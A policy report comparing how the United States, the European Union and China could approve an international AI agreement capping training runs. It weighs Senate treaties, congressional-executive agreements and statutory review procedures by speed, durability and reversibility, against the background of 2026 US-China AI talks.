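# Domestic approval routes for an international AI agreement: speed, durability and reversibility in the United States, the European Union and China

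## How a state becomes bound by an agreement, and what an approval route can change

An approval route is the procedure a government must follow under its own law before it can commit its country to an international agreement. The United States has three. The president can submit the text to the Senate as a treaty under Article II of the Constitution, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The president can also rely on an ordinary act of both houses of Congress, passed before or after the negotiation (a congressional-executive agreement), or on the president's constitutional powers alone (a sole executive agreement). In the European Union, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, takes the final decision, which EU law calls conclusion. In China, important treaties are ratified by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC),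 which acts between the Congress's yearly sessions. These procedures differ in how long they take and in how easily a later government can undo the result. Both differences matter for an agreement to limit advanced AI, because the technology changes within months and will outlast the governments now negotiating over it.

As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists, but Washington and Beijing are holding a series of talks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. President Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to the United States, and when it ended each government published its own account of what the two sides had agreed. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for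 incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the American wording next to that of China's State Council. The two passages nearly match, but the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout and places the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November. The AI dialogue is seventh of the eight items on the full Chinese list, which appears in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

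Accounts of the U.S.-China AI dialogue gave few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthrough in the summit, though some experts thought the working groups were worth having.

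Some in Congress had wanted much more. On 23 September seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, wrote to Trump urging a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked for technical means of checking compliance, following the precedent of American and Soviet arms control, and asked the president to consider a mutual pause in development. They wanted stronger domestic safeguards without waiting for an agreement. The letter did not commit its signatories to vote for an agreement, and no Republicans signed it. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

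That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had nonetheless reached an understanding on military AI. The main evidence for it is Bessent's own spoken account, which he worded in two ways. In one version, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first would cover an AI system that routes supply trucks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military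 AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and so far neither has put anything through an approval route.

### From an agreed text to a working rule

Suppose the United States and China went further and negotiated an agreement with real limits, open to the European Union. Each party would cap the size of AI training runs on its territory, report serious AI incidents to the others, and admit inspectors to the data centres where large runs take place. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The incident reports would build on the channel of September 2026, the inspections would meet the senators' demand for verification, and the cap would be a milder version of the pause the senators raised. Researchers have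 published complete drafts of AI agreements, some of them much more elaborate, but this simple one is enough to test the approval routes.

Once negotiators have settled the wording of an agreement, representatives of each side sign it. Signature fixes the text, so nobody can then change a clause without going back to the other side. For a significant agreement, signature usually does no more than this. According to *International Law and Agreements*, a survey for the US Congress (Mulligan 2023), most modern treaties take effect only after the parties also exchange or deposit instruments of ratification.

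Domestic approval comes next, but a vote in favour does not create an international obligation. When the US Senate approves a treaty, for example, it permits the president to ratify, but the president may still decline. The Senate can also attach conditions that the president must accept in order to ratify. As Mulligan explains, a condition that changes American obligations needs the other party's acceptance too. Approval can therefore reopen negotiations after signature.

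Consent to be bound is the formal act by which a state takes on obligations towards the other parties. Two parties normally exchange signed instruments. If there are more, each deposits its instrument with a depositary, which may be a government or an international organisation. The obligations may not apply immediately, because the agreement enters into force on the date its text specifies, often a set number of days after the last required instrument arrives. If the text doesn't specify this, the agreement by default enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented.

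The example agreement would not by itself stop any training runs, because it binds governments and companies do most of the training. A government needs power under its own law to forbid oversized runs, demand incident reports from private firms, and give foreign inspectors access to their premises. Where it lacks that power, it needs implementing legislation. In the United States, for example, some treaty provisions bind the country internationally, but its courts cannot enforce them until Congress acts. A government that consents before legislating risks breaching the agreement as soon as it takes effect, and many governments prefer to pass the law first. The legislation can therefore easily delay the steps that logically come before it.

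States can shorten the sequence by agreeing that signature alone will bind them. This merges the first and third stages, so each government must have its approval before it signs. States can also agree to apply some or all of the text provisionally while approvals are pending.

### Promises outside the sequence

Many commitments between governments never go through this sequence, because the governments do not intend them to be binding. Mulligan calls these non-binding instruments. They create no obligation under international law and leave existing legal powers unchanged, though a government that breaks one may face political consequences. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the governments intended, which lawyers judge mainly from the wording. "Shall" and a clause on entry into force suggest a binding agreement, while "intends to" and "will" suggest a non-binding one.

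A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. The memorandum on crisis communication that the American and Chinese militaries promised in September 2026 could therefore be binding or non-binding, depending on how they draft it. The AI dialogue and incident channel are easier to classify. Two separate press statements, using different terms, announced an intention to "exchange views", which looks like little more than a non-binding commitment.

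The lack of a written text would not by itself prevent the Shenzhen understanding from being legally binding. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat about Greenland. But the minister was answering a request on a definite question, and nothing in Bessent's account suggests that Trump or Xi meant to take on a legal duty. A duty with two incompatible wordings would also be hard to enforce.

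A non-binding commitment is attractive because it needs no approval route. Trump and Xi could create the AI dialogue during a three-day visit, and either could let it lapse without breaking any law. A non-binding commitment may be good enough for exchanging views, but it is a weaker basis for a training cap, which each side would keep only as long as it believed the other was keeping it too.

### Why international law treats the American routes alike

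The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for making agreements. China is a party, the United States signed in April 1970 but has not ratified, and the EU cannot join because only states can. Among the three, the rules would therefore apply as customary international law, meaning general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Mulligan reports that American courts and the executive branch generally accept that the Convention reflects custom on many matters. However, the former official Stephen Rademaker testified at a Senate hearing in 2016 that the Senate believes the Convention departs from custom in important respects.

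Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". It also leaves each state free to use the word differently at home. In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that has received the Senate's consent, and any other binding agreement is an executive agreement. All three American forms are treaties under Article 2.

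Articles 11 to 14 then cover how a state expresses consent. Article 11 lists signature, an exchange of instruments, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession and any other means the parties agree on. Under Article 12, signature is enough if the text provides for that or the negotiating states otherwise intended it, and Article 13 has a similar rule for exchanged instruments. Article 14 covers ratification, acceptance and approval. None of these articles mentions a legislature. Ratification in this sense is an act that one state addresses to others, and how the government gets the authority to do it is a domestic matter.

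Under Article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If Congress refused to pass a statute capping training runs, the United States would be in breach of the example agreement, just as it would be if the president had ordered a run above the cap.

Article 46 contains one narrow exception. A state can have its consent set aside if giving it violated the state's own law on who may conclude treaties, but only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. "Manifest" means objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice. Nigeria made a version of this argument against Cameroon over a boundary declaration that the Nigerian head of state had signed in 1975 without the approval that Nigeria said its constitution required. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002.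 The Court accepted that rules about who can sign for the state are fundamental. But it held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the state has properly publicised it, and that states have no general duty to keep up with each other's constitutional law.

An American government that wanted to disown a predecessor's sole executive agreement on AI would face an even harder task. Mulligan notes that the United States makes most of its international commitments outside the Senate procedure. Because this has long been normal American practice, China could hardly be expected to see it as an obvious constitutional violation. An agreement in which a president purported to impose new criminal penalties on companies without Congress might come closer to being one.

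If the example agreement entered into force, the United States would owe China the same cap, reports and access whichever approval route the president had used. Within the United States, the route affects when the government can consent and whether courts and agencies must apply the agreement. It may also affect whose cooperation a later president needs to leave it. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to care about these differences as evidence of how the United States is likely to behave.

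### What a signature already costs

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification has a limited duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has consented to be bound but is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

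Article 18 requires much less than performance. Between signature and ratification of the example agreement, neither country would have to file an incident report or admit an inspector. It is harder to say what Article 18 requires for the cap on training runs. A company that finished a run slightly above the limit before ratification would do the agreement little damage. A government that rushed through a run a hundred times the limit, to have the resulting model before the cap applied, would defeat much of the agreement's purpose, and the other side could fairly call that a breach. Someone could reply that a cap on future runs doesn't cover models that already exist. Courts have given little guidance on what counts as a breach, so negotiators who worry about a race during the approval period would do better to include an interim freeze that applies from signature.

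A state can also end the duty easily. The United States signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000. In May 2002, a new administration ended the duty simply by sending the United Nations a letter saying that the United States did not intend to become a party.

### Speed, durability and reversibility

This report compares the routes by speed, durability and reversibility. Speed is the number of days from the signing of an agreed text to the date it binds the state. It excludes the negotiation, which may take far longer. An average over approved agreements can mislead because it omits those that never won approval. If a route takes eight months when it succeeds but fails half the time, an average of eight months overstates its speed.

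Durability is how long a commitment stays in force in practice, from its entry into force until a party withdraws, the text expires or the parties openly abandon it. For agreements still in force, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum. Reversibility is how few actors are needed to end the commitment lawfully and how little time they need. A president's non-binding promise is the most reversible, because the president can end it alone and without notice. The agreement's own text normally sets the notice period, so two agreements approved by the same route can have different notice periods.

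A commitment can be both durable and easy to reverse, because durability depends on what governments actually do and reversibility on what the law lets them do. A commitment that one official could end tomorrow may last for decades because nobody wants to end it.

The speed of approval also affects durability because of the electoral calendar. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. If the two leaders signed the example agreement in Miami this December and approval took twenty months, the agreement would be in force for about five months before a new president could reconsider it.

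Everything so far concerns one state at a time, while an agreement starts only when every party whose consent it requires has given it. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the times that the required parties take to consent, and w is the waiting period in the text, the time from signature to entry into force is

T = max(a₁, a₂, …) + w.

In an invented example, approval takes one month in the United States, five in China and twenty in the EU, and the agreement starts one month after the last required approval. If the text requires only the United States and China to approve, the agreement starts after six months. If it also requires the EU, it starts after twenty-one. In the first case, the American government could choose a route that took five months without delaying the start. The faster party could therefore use the time it has to wait for the slower one to obtain a more durable form of approval.

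The risk of outright failure also grows with the number of parties whose approval is required. If each of three required parties had an 80 per cent chance of approving within two years, independently of the others, the chance of all three doing so would be only about 51 per cent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a severe example. It requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature in September 1996. The United States and China both signed it on the first day, but neither has ratified it.

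That is why the example agreement is open to the EU but does not require its consent at the start. The cap could begin between the United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, and the EU could join once its own procedure had finished. Both countries must consent for the agreement to start, but either could in effect end it by leaving, because the other would then have little reason to keep limiting its own training runs.

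## The Article II treaty: two-thirds of the US Senate

The Article II treaty is the only American approval route that the Constitution describes. It requires the Senate's "advice and consent", and the House of Representatives has no vote. As Mulligan recounts, George Washington went to the Senate in August 1789 to consult it about treaties he was planning with Native American nations, and observers reported that he vowed never to do so again. Presidents since then have generally negotiated treaties before going to the Senate, so senators usually receive a finished text and shape it mainly by attaching conditions to their consent.

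### The procedure

After signature, the executive branch writes an analysis of the treaty, including any legislation it would require, and the president sends the treaty to the Senate with a covering letter. There is no deadline for this, and some treaties never reach the Senate. *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) gives the example of an international convention on tobacco control. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging President George W. Bush to send it to the Senate, but six years into his own presidency he had not sent it either.

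The treaty then goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which usually holds hearings before it votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report the treaty to the full Senate with a favourable recommendation, an unfavourable one or none, or it can decline to act. Unlike a bill, which expires when a two-year Congress ends, a treaty stays with the Senate until the Senate takes final action on it or agrees to send it back. But if the committee has reported a treaty and the Congress ends before the full Senate finishes with it, the committee has to report it again.

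The majority leader decides when a reported treaty reaches the floor. Senators can first amend the text itself, though they often skip this. They then debate a resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's consent and contains any conditions they attach. Mulligan distinguishes three common types of condition. A reservation changes what the United States is obliged to do, an understanding records how it interprets a provision, and a declaration states the Senate's position on a related matter. In the example agreement, a reservation might exempt military training runs from the cap, and an understanding might specify that a run split between two data centres counts as one.

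The Senate needs a two-thirds vote only to approve the treaty or to shelve it indefinitely. A simple majority can add a condition, so 51 senators could attach one that China would refuse or that would turn some supporters against the treaty. Debate can continue indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to limit it to at most 30 more hours. If the Senate approves the treaty, the president then decides whether to ratify it.

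None of these steps has to take long. Senate rules require one day between the committee's report and floor action, and another between considering the treaty's text and considering the resolution of ratification, but the Senate can waive both by unanimous consent. The United States signed protocols admitting new members to NATO in March 2003, President Bush sent them to the Senate in April, and the Senate approved them in May.

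### How treaties stall

A treaty with 67 supporters can always get the 60 votes needed to end debate, but doing so takes days of floor time that the majority leader could use for other business. Richard Lugar, then the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, complained in 2009 that leaders of both parties were unwilling to give treaties that time. Kelley and Pevehouse built their theory of delay on this competition for floor time. Few voters care about most treaties, so even a popular one can lose its place to domestic business. A senator with no hope of defeating a treaty can still delay it for years by refusing the unanimous consent that would let it pass quickly.

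*Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018* (Taylor 2019) describes the same problem. Taylor was a lawyer for the committee in those years. By tradition, the chairman takes up an item only if the senior member from the other party agrees, which in practice gives that member a veto. The Senate approved eighteen treaties in the period. Seventeen dealt with narrow subjects such as extradition and fisheries, and passed unanimously without using floor time. Committee staff tried to keep outside campaign groups from noticing them. The eighteenth, on Montenegro's accession to NATO, passed by 97 to 2.

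In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short of two-thirds. Several Republicans who had signalled support changed their minds after a campaign led by a home-schooling association. The Foreign Relations Committee tried again in the next Congress, with two hearings, thirteen witnesses and a draft resolution containing three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations. The draft answered the objection about home-schooling, but opponents found others, and the treaty never had the votes to return to the floor. Such conditions can settle an honest disagreement about what a treaty means, but they do much less to reassure senators who are worried about a campaign against them.

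### How long consent takes

Kelley and Pevehouse assembled 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. The Senate then took two years on average to approve a treaty. About a quarter never completed the process. The waits varied widely, with standard deviations of four years or more and maximums of over forty. A few extreme cases raise the averages, so a typical treaty probably moves faster.

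These figures leave out bilateral treaties, which mostly follow standard forms and which the Senate often approves in batches. The Senate can approve them quickly. *About Treaty Documents*, a congressional listing, shows that the Senate received a legal assistance treaty with Kazakhstan in March 2016 and approved it that September. An AI agreement with China would be bilateral at first, but it would not be routine, so the multilateral figures are the better guide.

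The study also found that presidents took longer to send treaties to the Senate when their own party held more seats in Congress. A rise in the party's share from 35 to 50 per cent added almost three years to the predicted median wait. The suggested explanation is that a president with a friendly Congress uses the opportunity to pass domestic laws instead. The Senate also approved more multilateral treaties in presidential election years (about 8.5 on average) than in years with no national election (4.2). By this reasoning, Trump, who is about to face a hostile Congress, will have less to lose by working on a treaty, and 2028 could be a better year for one than 2027. But the pattern comes mostly from little-known treaties and may not hold for one that a president negotiated in person.

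The Senate has since approved treaties less often. Its recorded votes after 2018 add at least eight approvals to Taylor's eighteen: four tax protocols and North Macedonia's accession to NATO in 2019, the joint accession of Finland and Sweden to NATO and an amendment on refrigerant gases in 2022, and a tax treaty with Chile in 2023. That makes at least 26 since 2013, or about two a year. The total may be somewhat higher because the Senate approves some treaties without recording individual votes.

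### Three treaties

The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear test explosions. The tax treaty with Chile prevents both countries from taxing the same income. Based on subject matter alone, one would expect the tax treaty to have been the easiest for the Senate to approve.

| Treaty | Signed | Sent to the Senate | Senate vote | Signature to vote |
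|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | April 2010 | May 2010 | December 2010, 71–26 | 8 months |
| Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | September 1997 | October 1999, 48–51 | 3 years |
| Chile tax treaty | February 2010 | May 2012 | June 2023, 95–2 | 13 years |

New START moved quickly because the people who could have stalled it wanted it to pass. Obama sent it to the Senate within five weeks of signing it, and both the committee's Democratic chairman, John Kerry, and its senior Republican, Lugar, supported it. Delay would also have prolonged a gap in inspections, since the previous treaty had expired in December 2009 and American inspectors could no longer visit Russian nuclear sites. Obama's promise to spend heavily on modernising the American arsenal helped win over Republicans, and the Senate recorded an understanding about missile defence. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011,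 303 days after signature.

The vote took place after the midterm elections of November 2010 but before the new Congress met. In *Treaty Ratification During Lame Duck Sessions*, Spalding and Leutheuser (2010) questioned whether the Senate had ever approved a major treaty in such a period, and cited the constitutional amendment that had shortened it. The Democrats had reason not to wait, because with 58 seats they needed nine Republican votes if every senator voted, and with 53 seats in the new Senate they would have needed fourteen. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty.

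The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, held no hearings on the Test-Ban Treaty for two years because he wanted President Clinton to submit two other agreements first. Democrats demanded action, and in the autumn of 1999 the majority leader, Trent Lott, offered them a vote within two weeks. They accepted before they had secured enough support. Sixty-two senators then signed a letter asking for a postponement, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused it. The treaty did not win even a simple majority. Its critics argued that monitors might miss small explosions and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons. A cap on AI training runs would face similar objections about monitoring and future need.

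The tax treaty with Chile had very few opponents. But Rand Paul, a Republican senator, objected for years to the financial information that tax treaties allow governments to exchange, and successive majority leaders chose not to use floor time to overcome his objection. The committee approved the treaty more than once and had to start again when a Congress ended. After the United States rewrote its corporate tax law in 2017, the Senate added two reservations to make the treaty fit the new law. Chile had to agree to them, and the treaty entered into force only in December 2023. An AI agreement could go out of date much sooner. If developers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a cap on computation that had spent three years in committee might no longer restrain any of them.

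### Counting to 67

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, rounded up. That is 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. New START needed 65 because 97 senators voted.

Before the midterms, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). In the Senate that meets in January 2027, the Democratic caucus will have 56 seats and Republicans 44 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). If every Democrat supported the example agreement, it would need twenty Republican votes today and eleven in January. Supporters therefore have reason to wait for the new Senate, the reverse of the situation in 2010. Republicans will still have enough seats to defeat any treaty, since that takes only 34 votes.

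A treaty's chances also depend on which president sends it to the Senate. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A Senate with a Democratic majority approved it by 93 to 5 the following May, and it entered into force on 1 June, less than six months after signature. Republican senators who might have fought a Democratic president's treaty had a reason to support Reagan's. If Trump asked for an AI treaty, many Republicans would probably follow him, and finding eleven Republican votes might be the easy part. A Democratic president could have much more trouble with the same text.

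Trump is also the main obstacle, because only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported in September that Trump rejected calls to slow AI development.

### What senators have said

Democrats have made nearly all the public calls for a formal agreement. Seventeen of them wrote to Trump in September. Three days earlier, Sanders (2026), an independent who sits with the Democrats, went further, calling for a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He cited Reagan and Gorbachev as the model.

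The party is not united, though. After Trump's visit to China in May, Semafor quoted three senators on the planned AI talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was "very wary". He doubted that China was trustworthy and expected the talks to lead to intellectual property theft. James Lankford, a Republican, was the most favourable of the three and wanted the two countries to discuss limits "just so there is some kind of international agreement".

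Lankford's remark stands out because other Republicans who worry about AI have concentrated on domestic rules. Todd Young pressed the White House for more oversight, warning of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). John Thune, the majority leader until January, said that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without giving up the American lead (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). John Kennedy tried and failed to advance an AI "emergency button" bill by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). These senators accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but none of them was talking about a treaty with China.

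Both parties agree most readily on keeping advanced chips away from China. A bill by the Republican Tom Cotton would require location tracking on such chips, and the sponsors of another, on chipmaking equipment, include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and Jim Risch, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren argued for export controls on the same day that she signed the letter asking for an agreement. The two positions are compatible, and location tracking could help inspectors check a cap on training runs. But China objects to the controls and might ask the United States to relax them in return for accepting a cap. Relaxing them could lose the treaty votes in both parties. Zhang and Kim (2026), in *A Congress Reacting to an Executive-Led U.S.-China Relationship*, counted 67 China-related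 bills in the first half of the year and interpreted many of them as attempts to limit what Trump might concede to China.

Even with Sanders and Lankford added to the seventeen, at most nineteen senators are on record in favour of some kind of agreement, and they may have quite different agreements in mind.

### Whether the price is worth paying

The best argument for the Article II route is that 67 votes almost always have to come from both parties, so a later president who wanted to abandon the agreement would face senators from the president's own party who had voted for it. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) found that treaties last longer than congressional-executive agreements. China's negotiators could also infer from a successful vote that the president probably has the support to carry out the agreement.

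The Senate's conditions can bring out disagreements over the agreement's meaning before either country is bound. The example agreement leaves a good deal open, such as whether further training of a finished model counts towards the cap. Senators can make officials state their interpretation publicly in hearings, then write it into the resolution of ratification as an understanding. China would see that interpretation before the two sides exchanged instruments of ratification, and could object then. A dispute at that stage would do much less damage than an accusation of cheating two years later.

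The treaty route is slow unless almost everyone involved is in a hurry. Suppose Trump and Xi signed the example agreement in Miami in mid-December. At New START's pace, it would enter into force in October 2027, fifteen months before Trump leaves office. At the average pace Kelley and Pevehouse found, the Senate would approve it in the autumn of 2030, under a different president. An interim freeze could cover some of the gap, but either side could easily drop it. A failed vote would be worse than no vote. The Test-Ban Treaty went back to committee after its failed vote in 1999, and no president since has brought it to a second vote.

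Presidents have avoided the treaty route when they expected the Senate to reject an agreement. Taylor thought it "laughable" that Obama might have submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, because the Senate would have rejected it. Taylor also noted the odd result that narrow and obscure subjects get the strongest legal form while the most important ones get weaker commitments.

The cap in an AI agreement would also need implementing legislation. Kelley and Pevehouse expected treaties that need such legislation to wait longer for consent, since senators have to find time for both. A president who chose the Article II route would need 67 senators for the treaty and majorities in both houses for the implementing law. A president who could count on only 60 senators would do better to ask Congress to approve the agreement and pass the law in a single act.

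## Congressional-executive agreements: a majority of both houses

Congress can commit the United States to an international agreement the same way it makes any other federal law, by a majority vote in each house and the president's signature. It can authorise a type of agreement before the president negotiates, or approve a particular text afterwards.

### Advance and later approval

Advance authority is by far the more common of the two. Oona Hathaway, then a law professor at Yale, estimated in a draft article from a New York University seminar that agreements of this kind make up about 80 per cent of American international legal commitments (IILJ, *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, 2009). The statutes that give this authority vary a good deal, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains. The Foreign Assistance Act lets the president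 supply military aid on almost any terms that would strengthen American security. The CLOUD Act, which covers electronic data sharing, permits agreements only with countries that protect privacy and civil liberties well, a condition China is very unlikely to meet.

No existing statute clearly allows a president to promise China a cap on private companies' training runs. The example agreement would therefore need Congress either to pass a new statute in advance or to approve the finished text.

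Congress usually approves major trade agreements after they are negotiated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025), Congress approved by statute all sixteen comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States entered into between 1985 and 2020. It has occasionally done the same for arms control agreements, such as the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972.

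The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) is the best-known case. President George H. W. Bush signed it with Canada and Mexico on 17 December 1992, a month before leaving office, and Bill Clinton took it to Congress. The implementing bill reached the House on 4 November 1993 and passed both houses within 16 days. The House approved it by 234 to 200 on 17 November, with most Democrats voting against their own president and Republicans supplying more than half of the votes in favour. The Senate approved it by 61 to 38 on 20 November. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, which would have been 66 of the 99, so NAFTA would have failed as a treaty. It entered into force on 1 January 1994, 380 days after signature.

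### What the filibuster does to the arithmetic

Special rules protected NAFTA from a filibuster, but most bills lack that protection. Opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill by prolonging debate until 60 senators vote to end it. A president who sends Congress an agreement as an ordinary bill therefore needs 60 senators in practice, only seven fewer than a treaty needs when all 100 vote. Absences narrow the gap, because ending debate takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, while a treaty needs two-thirds of those present. If 90 senators were present and voting, both would need 60 votes.

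A congressional-executive agreement needs seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, but the president also has to win over the House. That is a real obstacle for an agreement that needs no new law, but it adds little difficulty for the example agreement, whose training cap needs the House's vote anyway. By Altimari and Lesniewski's count, made after election night, the Democratic caucus will have 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January. An AI bill backed by all 56 would need four Republican votes, compared with eleven for a treaty.

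A simple majority of senators could also abolish the filibuster for bills, as majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. They would be unlikely to do so for one AI agreement, because the change would help the other party when it regained control.

### Trade promotion authority

Congress has instead created faster procedures for particular kinds of agreement. The most elaborate is trade promotion authority, also known as fast track. Congress sets goals for trade negotiations in a statute and promises a quick vote on any agreement that meets them.

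Under the latest version, passed in 2015, the president had to notify Congress 90 days before starting negotiations and again 90 days before signing. After signature, the president submitted the final text, a draft implementing bill and a statement of the administrative changes the agreement would require. The two houses had at most 90 days of session to vote after members introduced the bill, so the president largely controlled the timing. Members could not amend or filibuster the bill, and a simple majority was enough to pass it. A committee that did not act on the bill automatically lost control of it, but the agreement could not take effect if the houses never voted.

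Either house can suspend the deadlines, because each can change its own rules. In April 2008 President George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of the House leadership, and within days the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadlines for it. Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, had contrasted the progress of such trade agreements with the Law of the Sea Convention, which had been stalled in the Senate since 1994. She expected Congress to approve at least one more trade agreement that year. Congress approved none until October 2011, almost five years after the United States and Colombia had signed their agreement.

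Members of Congress can force changes to a signed agreement even when they cannot amend it. The Trump administration signed a successor to NAFTA in November 2018, but House Democrats withheld their support until the three governments had revised its labour and enforcement provisions. The agreement entered into force in July 2020, nineteen months after the original signature. China's negotiators could face similar demands over an AI agreement.

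Trade promotion authority expired on 1 July 2021, and Congress had not renewed it when the Congressional Research Service updated its trade report in September 2025. Renewal would probably not help with AI, because the procedure is for agreements that reduce tariffs and other barriers to trade, which a cap on training runs would not do.

### Agreements that take effect unless Congress objects

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, allows an agreement to take effect if Congress does nothing. It governs the agreements that the United States must have with another country before exporting reactors or nuclear fuel to it. The president submits the proposed text, an assessment of the risk that the exports might contribute to weapons, and a written finding that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to American security. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session, the first 30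 for consultation with committees and the next 60 for review by Congress as a whole. If it does not act in that time, the president may bring the agreement into force. An agreement that does not meet all of the Act's conditions against the spread of nuclear weapons needs a vote of approval instead.

To stop an ordinary section 123 agreement, opponents must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so an agreement can survive with the support of 34 senators, the same number that can defeat a treaty. The Act originally let the two houses block an agreement without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such provisions were unconstitutional. According to Hathaway's draft, Congress lost much of its remaining influence over agreements authorised in advance with that ruling.

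The United States and China signed their current nuclear cooperation agreement under section 123 on 13 April 2015. President Obama submitted it to Congress eight days later, and it entered into force on 29 October, 199 days after signature. Neither house voted to approve it, and it took effect about three months faster than New START did.

A similar agreement with Russia took far longer. Bush submitted it in May 2008, within days of signature, then withdrew it after Russia's war with Georgia that August. Obama resubmitted it in May 2010. The 90-day review period excludes breaks of more than three days by either house, and it starts again if a Congress ends first. The review therefore finished only in December, shortly before the old Congress ended. The agreement entered into force in January 2011, thirty-two months after signature. If the president submitted an AI agreement under such a rule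 this December, its review would have to start again in January.

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 worked differently again, because it did not authorise an agreement. President Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme and intended to carry out the American side by waiving sanctions, which existing statutes allowed. Congress passed the Act to block any waivers until it had examined the deal. The Senate passed it 98 to 1, with Tom Cotton against.

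The Act gave the president five days after reaching an agreement to send Congress the text with all its annexes and a report on how the United States would detect cheating. Congress then had 30 calendar days to review it, or 60 if the text arrived between 10 July and 7 September. If Congress did nothing in that time, the president could start waiving sanctions. The text arrived on 19 July, so the 60-day period applied. In September opponents tried to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote, but only 58 senators voted to end debate, two short of the 60 needed. The filibuster, which normally makes agreements harder to approve, thus kept Congress from rejecting this one. Williams notes in *Text and Structure in Historical Context* that Congress failed to use a review power it had given itself almost unanimously.

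| Procedure | When the clock starts | Time allowed | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade promotion authority | Members introduce the implementing bill | Up to 90 days of session | The agreement fails |
| Section 123 | The president submits the text | 90 days of continuous session | The agreement can take effect |
| Iran review act | The president sends the full text and reports | 30 or 60 calendar days | The president can waive sanctions |

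A review act modelled on the Iran law would do little to block a cap on training runs. The Iran law worked by suspending a power the president already had, and no president has a comparable statutory power to cap private training. Such an act could matter if China demanded looser chip export controls in return for the cap, because the president can relax many of those controls without a new law.

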